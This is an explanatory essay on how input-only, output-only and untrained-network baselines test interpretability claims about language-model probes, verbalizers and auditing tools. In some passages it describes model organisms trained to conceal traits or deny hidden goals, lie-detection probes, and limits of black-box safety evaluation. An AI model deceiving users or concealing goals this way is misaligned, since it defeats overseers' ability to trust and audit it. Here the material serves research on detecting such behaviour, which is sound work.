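# Input-only and output-only baselines as controls for interpretability claims

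## What do interpretability papers claim, and what are the baselines?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model between the text going in and the text coming out. Its methods turn the numbers a neural network computes along the way into something a person can use, such as a warning that the model is lying or a ranking of the words that drove an answer. A baseline is a simpler method for the same task. An input-only baseline uses only the text the model received, and an output-only baseline uses only what the model produced. When a baseline scores as well as the interpretability method, the method may have found nothing beyond what that text already shows.

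A researcher might train a small classifier on a chatbot's internal activations and report that it distinguishes lies from honest answers 90% of the time. If a classifier that only counts the words in the same conversations would have done as well, the result may reflect a property of the conversations rather than of the chatbot.

### From prompt to output

A language model first splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model then looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers. At this stage, the embedding for "bat" mixes two meanings, the animal and the sports equipment.

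The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as making two additions to a running total. An attention step adds information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal meaning if "baseball" came before it. A feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately and adds the result. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by a matrix, which gives one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and starts again.

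Activations are the vectors that the target model, meaning the model under study, computes as it processes text. If the weights are fixed, the text so far fully determines the activations, so they can't contain any information about a prompt that the prompt itself lacks. Anything they add must come from the weights, through what the model learned in training and what it worked out about the text by applying that learning. White-box methods, which read or change activations, gradients or weights, could be useful because of what the model adds in this way.

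### Five families of methods

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. The most common kind multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight, sums the products and converts the total into a probability. The lie detector above is a probe, and a researcher needs examples of lies to train or test it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) produced these by having models answer trivia questions twice, once under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that encouraged honesty and once under one that encouraged lying. They count a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it is false. As evidence of belief, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

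*Attribution* scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output. The simplest version deletes a token and records how far the probability of the answer falls. If a chatbot under the instruction "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist" answers that the Moon landing was faked, deleting "conspiracy" should lower the probability of that answer substantially. Other versions use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each input vector. One of these, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a reference input, such as a blank one, to the real input. Attribution researchers also call that reference a "baseline", but it is a setting of the method, not a rival predictor.

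Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to label. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers hope each feature will represent one concept. Another language model then usually writes a short *feature description* from passages in which the feature is active. The same procedure works on neurons. For example, Keller and Eisenmann cite GPT-4's description of a GPT-2 neuron, "this neuron activates for military related words". Researchers score a description by how well it predicts when the neuron or feature is active.

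A *verbalizer* is a language model that takes the activations of another model, the target, as input and describes them in words. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the verbalizer's prompt contains a question and placeholder tokens. The method adds the target's activation vectors to the verbalizer's vectors at those placeholders. For example, the target might have read a passage about someone named Alice, and the question might be which country Alice comes from.

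*Auditing tools* are whatever an investigator uses to find behaviour that a model conceals, including the methods above when the investigator doesn't know what the behaviour is. Confirmed cases of concealment are scarce, so researchers build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known trait. Cooney and colleagues trained one to believe that its user is female. It uses feminine word forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. An auditor who didn't know about the training could run a lie probe on the denials.

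### Four kinds of claim

"The probe detects lying" can mean four things, and they need different evidence.

A claim about lying in a model's activations can mean that lying is *decodable*, meaning that a classifier can predict it from the activations better than chance. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) discuss the similar case of refusal, where a model declines a request. Refusal is decodable from a layer if its probability given that layer's activations differs from its overall probability. In their view, this does not yet justify saying that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there.

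A stronger claim is that the model *uses* the decoded information. To show this, a researcher has to change the activations and observe the effect on behaviour, for example by overwriting the vector at one layer and checking whether the model starts or stops refusing. Predicting refusal from the activations is not enough, because some other concept in an earlier layer could be causing both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists among the field's persistent errors the practice of measuring whether a concept can be decoded and then reporting that the network computes it.

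Much of interpretability's appeal comes from the claim that it can reveal *privileged information*. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, use the term for information that a researcher can get by inspecting internal states but not through black-box access such as prompting. Even a probe that detected lying perfectly would not meet this standard if the lie were evident from the conversation. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, study a task that comes close to a pure case, in which the verbalizer has to recover a secret word that the target model learned in training but never outputs.

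Lastly, a paper can claim that a method is *useful or takes little compute*, whatever it shows about the model. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes that flag conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. They acknowledge that a large language model can judge this by reading the conversation. They argue for the probes because these reuse activations the chatbot has already computed, and so need roughly a millionth of the compute of a language-model monitor. Matching a mid-sized monitor supports that argument, but it would be a problem for a claim of privileged information.

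### Input-only baselines and their precedent

The practice of withholding the information a test is meant to depend on comes from dataset design. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers read a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. Two groups later trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. Without a premise there is nothing to infer from, so accuracy should have stayed near 34%, the score from always giving the most common label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got 67% with a classifier that uses only words and word pairs. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in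 Natural Language Inference*, got 69% with a neural model and beat the most-common-label score on six of the ten datasets they tried. On one of those six, their model also beat the best published result, 86.6% to 80.6%.

The crowd workers' habits explain much of this. Asked to contradict a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". Across the dataset, negation was associated with contradiction, and so was the word "sleeping", because saying that someone is asleep contradicts almost any activity in a photo. Gururangan and colleagues retested three leading systems on only the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong, and the best system's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 72.7%.

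However, a high score without the premise can reflect world knowledge rather than an artefact. Poliak and colleagues found that their model correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient", judgements that don't require the premise. A strong input-only baseline for an interpretability method can succeed in the same way.

An *input-only baseline* is a predictor that gets the same input as the target model but none of its activations, other internals or outputs. In a dataset from *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), three models answered factual questions both as "a helpful assistant" and as a persona such as a conspiracy theorist. The assistant's answers were true and the persona's false, and the researchers count the false ones as lies because they contradict the model's default answers. A lie probe trained on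 these conversations might learn to recognise lying, but a one-line input-only rule that checks whether the system prompt is the assistant's would get every case right. Von Klinski and colleagues point this out and note that several earlier lie probes had training data with the same weakness. They therefore made a second version in which the true and false answers both follow the persona's prompt, so the rule no longer works, although the answers may still differ in style.

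When no single phrase determines the label, the usual baseline is a word-count classifier. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes one for a probe that flags unsafe prompts. The baseline represents each prompt by how often each vocabulary word occurs, with counts scaled down for words that most prompts contain and up for rare words (TF-IDF). A classifier of the same type as the probe then learns one weight per word, so the two differ only in using word counts instead of activations. The paper also tests baselines that use short character sequences or only the prompt's length. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) summarizes the comparison as the probe's best accuracy minus that of the strongest baseline.

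Word counts ignore order and meaning, but richer baselines capture some of both. *Represented but misread* (2026) includes a probe on the average of the text's embeddings before any layer has processed them. These embeddings come from the target model, so the baseline still uses some of the model's internals, but it isolates what the layers contribute. The hardest baseline to beat is a capable language model reading the same text. Li and colleagues give an ordinary copy of the target model the original passage and the verbalizer's question. McKenzie and colleagues use both prompted language models and language models trained on the task.

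### Output-only baselines, further questions and untrained networks

An *output-only baseline* uses only the target model's answers, reasoning text or output probabilities. For the lie probe, the simplest one counts words in the answers. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) does this for probes that detect a model flattering its user. Cooney and colleagues ran another alongside their probes, in which a language model reads the target's written reasoning and judges whether the target lied.

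The model's own confidence can also serve as a baseline. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) asks the model whether a statement is correct or incorrect, then divides the probability of "correct" by the combined probability of the two answers. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) ask "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the log-probabilities of "No" and "Yes". Both methods require asking the model an extra question, so an auditor working only from old transcripts could not use them.

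A *black-box baseline* is any comparison method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, including methods that ask the model further questions. The right baseline depends on where in the conversation the probe takes its activations. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models deciding whether to intervene, and compares probes with a word-count classifier on the prompt. It reports that the probes' lead is much larger after the model has written out its reasoning. By then the activations reflect the reasoning as well as the prompt, but the classifier still has only the prompt. Part of the lead could therefore come from the reasoning text, and giving the classifier that text too would show how much.

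In the *untrained-network control*, the researcher runs the same interpretability analysis on a network of the same design with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, but different words still produce different activations in it. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a probe could partly predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from the activations of a randomly initialised model. A lie probe trained on the persona dataset would probably work on a random network too, because the two kinds of system prompt use different words. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applies the control to SAEs to check whether good feature descriptions depend on anything the model learned.

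| Claim about the lie probe | What tests it |
|---|---|
| Lying is decodable from the activations | Always guessing the commonest label; the untrained-network control shows whether training matters |
| The model uses this information when it lies | None of the baselines; it takes an intervention on the activations |
| The probe reveals something the conversation does not | Input-only and output-only baselines with all the text that the activations reflect |
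| The probe is useful or cheap | The best black-box monitor a user could afford, with costs stated |

How well a text baseline can compete with a lie probe also depends on the kind of lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues call a falsehood contextual if the conversation itself contains the contradicting fact, and introspective if the label depends on what the specific model believes. A careful reader of the transcript can catch a contextual lie, such as a model misreporting the result of a search it has just run. In one of their tests of introspective lies, two model organisms deny having the same hidden goal, and the denial is true of one and false of the other. Once the written reasoning is removed, the transcripts have the same form, so a classifier that reads only the text has no basis for telling the true denial from the false one.

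## What follows when a baseline matches an interpretability method?

A match means different things depending on whether the label describes the text (such as whether a prompt is unsafe) or the model (such as whether it has a hidden goal).

### Activations hold no extra information about the input

Mutual information measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a property T and a source R, such as a vector of activations, it is

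I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T), the entropy of T, is the uncertainty about T before anyone looks at R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If T is whether a prompt is unsafe, and half of all prompts are, H(T) is 1 bit. A source that always reveals T has 1 bit of mutual information with it, and a source unrelated to T has none.

According to the data-processing inequality, processing can lose information but never add it. For any text S and any fixed function f,

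I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

A language model with fixed weights is such a function, and its activations are the result. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied the inequality to BERT, a language model that researchers were then probing for grammar. They also argued that if no two sentences produce the same activations, some function maps the activations back to the sentence. The inequality applies to that function too, so the sentence can't contain more information than the activations, and the two amounts must be equal. They concluded that, under this definition of probing, looking for syntax in the activations is "nonsensical", because the answer already follows from the theorem.

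Pimentel and colleagues assumed that every sentence has its own activations. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots. For any two different prompts, the distance between their activations at the last token is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that randomly drawn weights have no chance of landing in it. The researchers ruled out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. They also proved that ordinary training does not move the weights into the thin set. Because the proof ignores the rounding that real computers do, they also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts, and found no two prompts with the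 same activations.

They then recovered prompts from activations. Their algorithm works through the prompt one token at a time, running the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed activation at that position. On GPT-2 Small it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, in about 28 seconds each. An older method that searches for prompts by following gradients recovered none of them, even though the activations contained the whole prompt.

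### Information that is easier to use

Mutual information doesn't reflect this difference, because it is defined for a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. A reader who could try every key would learn as much from the encrypted text as from the original, so the two have the same mutual information with the message's topic. A reader with limited computing power learns almost nothing about the topic until someone decrypts the text.

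Their alternative begins with a choice of V, the family of predictors that the reader may use. For example, V might contain only linear classifiers. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach when it predicts Y from X, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without X. The usable information is the difference:

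I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this quantity equals mutual information, so the data-processing inequality holds. With a smaller V, processing can increase it. A linear probe may therefore find a property in a middle layer that no linear classifier could find in the words, because the earlier layers have made it linearly decodable.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, used the encryption example in reply to Pimentel and colleagues. They agreed about the mutual information but concluded that probing should measure something else. Pimentel and colleagues had themselves asked for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction". Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed another measure of it, the length of the shortest message that could convey the labels to someone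 who already has the activations. The message must describe the probe and correct its errors, so describing a complicated probe adds to the length.

I think the reply succeeds, but it makes every result depend on the choice of reader. When a linear probe beats a linear classifier trained on word counts, both readers have the same limits, so the model's layers have made the property easier to read. The layers may still have done this when a large language model reads the prompt and matches the probe, since the match means that another capable reader can do it too.

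Hewitt and colleagues also showed that subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can hide a contribution. Suppose a word-count classifier and a probe each get 80% of statements right, but make their mistakes on different statements. The difference is zero, yet a classifier with access to both might reach 90%. Conditional probing measures that improvement. It trains one probe on the baseline features B together with the activations φ(X), and another on B with zeros in place of the activations:

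Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0])

One test of conditional probing used ELMo, an early language model with two layers above its word embeddings. The property was part of speech, and the baseline was the embeddings. Subtracting the baseline's result from each layer's gave 0.20 bits for the lower layer and 0.16 for the upper one, which suggests that part-of-speech information fades between them. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the information that faded was already in the embeddings.

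### When the label belongs to the model

For a fixed set of weights, the data-processing inequality limits the information in activations to what the text contains. If a test covers several models, the activations also depend on which model processed the text, so they can contain information that the text doesn't.

If 50 of 100 models have a hidden goal and we ask all 100 the same question, an input-only predictor receives the same text 100 times. If it always answers "hidden goal", it is right for 50 of them. If it answers "hidden goal" with probability p, it is right for 50p + 50(1 − p) = 50 on average. More computing power or training data can't raise its expected accuracy above 50%. With a 70–30 split, the ceiling would be 70%. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, created the same situation in SNLI, an inference dataset with three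 labels. They copied each example three times, gave each copy a different label and replaced the premise with the name of that label. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis gets three identical inputs with different labels, so it can't do better than one in three.

A model can still beat such a ceiling trivially. In this dataset, a model that sees the premise scores 100% by reading off the label. Similarly, if all the models with a hidden goal came from one training run and all the others from another, a probe could learn to tell the runs apart without detecting anything about goals.

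The 50% ceiling doesn't apply to most tests, because they use a single model. With one model, even "this model believes the statement" is a fixed function of the statement, so a text classifier could learn it from enough labelled examples. If a probe beats the text baseline in such a test, it shows that the activations contain more usable information than the text. Li and colleagues suggest testing verbalizers more strictly, with inputs to which the verbalizer and the target model would respond differently. If the verbalizer's answer changes when it receives the target's activations, it is probably reading something about the target.

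Output-only baselines have no fixed ceiling of this kind, because outputs depend on the weights as well as the input. Output probabilities may even be enough to determine the whole prompt, because *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that different prompts lead to different output probabilities. But a baseline can only use a trait that shows in the outputs, and *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that testing can fail to establish whether a model has a trait if the test inputs rarely trigger it. If one input in 1,000 triggers the trait, 100 random tests will miss it about 90% of the time.

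### How much accuracy can internals add?

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit that applies to any white-box tool. An auditor wants to predict a model's yes-or-no answer Y to a new input X. The auditor already has a transcript D of earlier questions and answers, and the model's own explanation V of how it decides (unrelated to the family V above). W is the output of a white-box tool. The derivation has four steps.

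1. Let p be the probability of "yes" given D, V and X. The best guess is the likelier answer, which is right with probability ½ + |p − ½|.
2. Seeing W changes the probability to q, and the best guess is now right with probability ½ + |q − ½|. This can exceed the old figure by at most |q − p|. On average the change can't be negative, since the auditor is free to ignore W.
3. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the shift: |q − p| ≤ √(K/2). K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones.
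4. The average of K over all cases is, by definition, the conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X), meaning what W adds about Y for someone who already has the rest. An average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average (Jensen's inequality), so

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Information here is measured in nats, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats. If the tool adds 0.005 nats, the gain is at most √0.0025 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, and the gain is zero if the tool adds nothing.

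An auditor can come very close to this limit. Suppose the transcript puts the probability of "yes" at 50%, and the tool moves it to 55% or 45%, equally often. The tool adds almost exactly 0.005 nats, and accuracy rises from 50% to 55%. Suppose instead that the transcript puts "yes" at 90%, and the tool moves it to 95% or 85%, equally often. The tool now adds more information, about 0.014 nats, but accuracy doesn't change because the best guess is still "yes" every time. A tool can therefore add information and still only match the baseline on accuracy. The improvement would show up in a score that rewards well-calibrated probabilities.

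The limit also explains what Zhong and colleagues call the *elicitation confounder*. If an auditor could recover the behaviour from questions and answers alone, a white-box tool's apparent gain may come from better use of that material. The formula describes an ideal auditor, who has already extracted everything from D and V. A real auditor might miss a pattern in ten examples until a tool's output draws attention to the right column, and so score several points higher even though the tool added no new information. Zhong and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each tool with a black-box baseline that has the same transcript and is allowed the same number of questions. In Pando, they also control whether the models explain themselves truthfully, falsely or not at all.

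### Reading the result

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline matches the method | This test cannot establish privileged information | Whether the method reads the model's internals; whether the two succeed on the same cases |
| A strong, tuned baseline scores lower | The activations make the property easier to extract; if the input-only ceiling is known, beating it shows information from beyond the text | Whether a better reader of the text would catch up; whether the model uses the property |
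| A weak or untuned baseline scores lower | The method beats that particular baseline | Whether it beats the text |
| The baseline scores higher | The method misses something that the text makes available | Whether a better method could get it from the activations |

A baseline's match can suggest that a model ignores part of its input, but testing this takes an experiment on the model. Some researchers in natural language inference read too much into a match. After classifiers did well on SNLI without the premise, they concluded that models trained on the dataset don't learn to use premises. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this by choosing examples that simple models could solve by shortcuts and rewriting the premise so that the correct label changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her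 ox in a desert", the original premise had her walking an ox through a green field, and the new one put her on its back in the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would have kept its old answer. RoBERTa, trained on the ordinary dataset, gave the new correct answer in 76–90% of cases for five of the six kinds of label change. The figure was only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment, so the shortcuts may still have had some influence.

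An interpretability tool can also match a baseline even when it changes the answers. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), an AI agent predicted the results of experiments on a model's behaviour, either from the transcript alone or with one of three activation-based tools. None of the tools improved its predictions overall, even after an overnight search for better prompts and settings. The tools did change its answers, sometimes by revealing a useful association that the model had memorised, but about as often they missed what mattered or misled the agent. The result is good evidence against relying on these tools for that task, but only weak evidence that they extract no information from the model's activations.

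A baseline can also match a probe because the full input predicts little or nothing beyond what simple inputs do. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing each probe score between a floor, which is the best score from a chosen set of simple inputs, and a ceiling, the best score from the full input. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, and probed them for the total weight that the studies deserve. When the data changed, the probe's R² (the share of variance it explains) fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the available range before the change and 82% after it, so the drop in R² doesn't show that the model's representation got worse. If the floor after the change had been 0.45, even a perfect probe would have scored only 0.02 above it, which would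 have looked like a match.

A baseline's failure is just as easy to misread. Feng and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only classifier that scored 70.1% on SNLI. Adding one word, the last noun of the premise, raised the score to 74.6% and solved 15% of the examples that had seemed to require real inference. They also built a dataset that encodes each label in a pair of code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. Each code word occurs equally often with every label, so only the combination identifies the label. A word-count classifier can't solve this even if it is given both sentences, because it adds up a separate weight for each word. A probe could easily beat that classifier even though the label is still recoverable from the text alone.

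Tuning matters for similar reasons. For each of their estimates, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes with different settings and kept the best on validation data, for the baselines as well as for BERT. If they had tuned only the BERT probes this way, part of any lead over the baselines would have come from the search. With equal tuning, simple word embeddings gave more information about part of speech than BERT's activations in six of eleven languages, although the gap in Telugu was negligible. In theory this is impossible, since BERT's activations determine which word they came from, but the probes had too little training data to recover everything the activations contained.

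## Do probes for grammar and facts find more than the words contain?

Most English words have a usual part of speech. Zhang and Bowman found in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) that guessing each word's most common tag is right 89.9% of the time in a standard collection of newspaper text with 45 grammatical tags. A probe that tags 97% of words correctly therefore beats a method that ignores the rest of the sentence by only 7 points. Researchers developed controls for this problem while probing for grammar, and later applied similar ones to claims that language models contain maps and timelines.

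### Networks without training

Zhang and Bowman compared trained and untrained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. Their best trained network combined two language models, one reading forwards and one backwards. A probe on it tagged 97.0% of words correctly, compared with 93.8% for a probe on a network with random weights. On a harder task, with 1,327 tags describing how each word combines with the words around it, the probes tagged 93.1% of words correctly using the trained network and 85.4% using the untrained one. Guessing each word's most common tag was correct for 71.6%. On both tasks, the untrained network's improvement over guessing was more than half as large as the trained network's.

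A random network can do this because it mixes information about neighbouring words into each vector, and a probe with plenty of labelled examples can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by giving the probes only 1% of the labelled sentences. On parts of speech, the untrained network's score fell to 74.5%, below guessing (81.8%), but the best trained network still got 94.8%. They also trained probes to name a neighbouring word instead of a tag, and the untrained network beat every trained one. The trained network's success at tagging therefore can't come from memorised word combinations alone. Its lead over the untrained network grew from about 3 points to about 20 when the probe had fewer examples, so such a comparison is hard to interpret without knowing how many examples the probe had.

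Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, ran a similar comparison on sentence vectors. They combined trained word vectors using random networks, then compared the results with two trained encoders on ten tasks, such as judging sentiment or recognising paraphrases. On average, InferSent, which learns from labelled inference data, scored 1.7 points higher than the best random method. SkipThought, which learns to predict neighbouring sentences and took about a month to train, scored 0.4 points lower than the best random method, although its older word vectors put it at a disadvantage.

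Training mattered more when the task depended on word order. One task was to detect whether two adjacent words had been swapped. The probe was right 69.4% of the time with SkipThought's vectors, 62.9% with the best random network's, and 49.8%, which is chance, with those from a random method that ignores order. But that same method was the best at identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, with 97.1% against SkipThought's 79.9%.

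### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured the probe's capacity to memorise. Their *control task* for parts of speech has four steps:

1. Give each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawing each tag as often as it occurs in real text. "Dog" might become an adverb.
2. Relabel the text, so that "dog" is an adverb wherever it appears.
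3. Train the same kind of probe, on the same activations, to predict the random tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's *selectivity*.

The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can only predict them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang ran this test on ELMo, the two-layer language model from the conditional-probing test, and on an untrained network running on ELMo's word vectors.

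| Activations and probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1, linear probe | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 1, probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 1, probe with a much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo layer 2, linear probe | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network, linear probe | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

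Adding the large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by more than 20 on the random ones, so nearly all the extra capacity went into memorising. The control also changes how the layers compare. Random tags are much harder to memorise from ELMo's second layer, so Hewitt and Liang concluded that the probe there relies less on recognising individual words. Accuracy alone might suggest that this layer learned nothing about parts of speech, because it barely beats the untrained network.

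Pimentel and colleagues objected that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the prompt-based probe got 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other results suggested the opposite. Measuring description length is one alternative, and *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* argues that it removes the need to search for selective settings.

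Control tasks are still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies them to part-of-speech probes, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes a property. That is too strong if the question is what the network adds to the words, because a control task shows how much a probe can memorise and doesn't test whether the text alone is enough to predict the property. Static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers, tend to place nouns near other nouns, so a linear probe on them would probably be selective too, even though no network has processed the sentence.

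### Nonsense words

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tried to remove the meaning from sentences while keeping their grammar in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* They took sentences with known grammatical structure and replaced many of the words with invented ones of the same grammatical type, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". If a probe detects only grammar, it should do as well on these sentences as on the originals.

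They trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences, using activations from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. One predicts which pairs of words have a direct grammatical link, such as a verb and its subject. Its accuracy fell by 15.4 points on average on the nonsense sentences, but with BERT it was still 20.4 points above a baseline that used static word vectors and word positions. The other probe predicts how many links separate two words and is scored by rank correlation. BERT's lead over a baseline that used only sentence length fell from 0.078 on ordinary sentences to 0.037 on nonsense ones, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 did slightly worse than a rule that links each word to the next.

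The probes had therefore been using meaning to predict grammar. The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because the probes were not trained on invented words and may have performed poorly on unfamiliar input. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell drew no conclusion about what the models encode. BERT's remaining lead suggests that its activations reflect how words combine, but an untrained network would have been a useful baseline too. In Hewitt and Liang's tests, a simple probe for grammatical links scored 79.9% on an untrained network and 89.7% on ELMo's first layer, so a network with random weights that mixes information from neighbouring words can account for much of such a score.

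### Maps and timelines

The name "Caspian Sea" doesn't contain the sea's coordinates. A probe that predicts them needs knowledge from elsewhere, which language models acquire in training. The dispute is over whether the model holds this knowledge as something like a map or only as many associations between words.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2 and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. Probes on the largest model reached an R² of 0.91 for location and 0.84 for the year in which historical figures died. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged that if a model knew only which country each place was in, the probe could learn the countries' positions from its training labels and still produce a good map.

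Gurnee and Tegmark therefore held out one country at a time. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was, so random guessing scores 0.5. The error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was missing from the probe's training data. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but the wrong place, which Gurnee and Tegmark called weak evidence that the model had learned the geography. Earlier work had recovered locations from word vectors, but they considered its results weak and its samples small, and they did not test word vectors on their own data.

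Garg later measured how well the spelling of names alone predicts locations and dates. A predictor that only counts sequences of two to four characters reached an R² of 0.61 for places worldwide, helped by names that include a location, such as "Iowa's Dallas County". Probes on Llama-2 closed 70–77% of the gap between that score and a perfect one. For places within New York City, spelling reached 0.33, while the probes reached 0.22 on the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.36 on the largest, so these scores are not evidence that the models represent a map of the city. The evidence from the dates of songs, films and books is much stronger, since spelling reached only 0.16 and the probes reached 0.79–0.89.

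A spelling baseline is a weak test of the idea that models store associations. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested that idea more directly with static vectors, which summarise which words tend to appear together. These are not strictly an input-only baseline, since they carry information from billions of words of other text, but they test whether fixed associations would be enough. In the simplest version, Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name. A stronger version used one vector per Wikipedia article, so that places with the same name have different vectors. The table compares them on the same held-out items.

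| Source of the vectors | Places: R² (latitude / longitude) | Places: median error | Year of death: R² | Year of death: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words in the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B, a small language model | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
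| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

On places, the article vectors match Pythia's R² but have twice its median error, so they are less precise despite the equal R². They also have an advantage because the researcher supplies the right article, whereas a language model has to identify the place from its name.

Barenholtz argues that the language models' lead comes mostly from sorting places into countries. Predicting the average position of each place's country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude, higher than any of the probes. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlate with true latitude at only 0.36, compared with 0.25 for the article vectors. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, every method did worse than predicting the average position. On held-out historical periods, Llama-2 had a small advantage, with an R² of 0.19, while the static vectors scored below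 zero.

One of Barenholtz's own tests suggests that Llama-2 contains more geography than this. Barenholtz removed everything that a linear method could predict from the country, and a new probe on Llama-2's activations still ordered places within countries, with a correlation of 0.55 for latitude. Also removing what the averaged word vectors could predict lowered the correlation only to 0.46. Llama-2 therefore has some local detail that those vectors don't account for, though this detail contributes little to the worldwide score.

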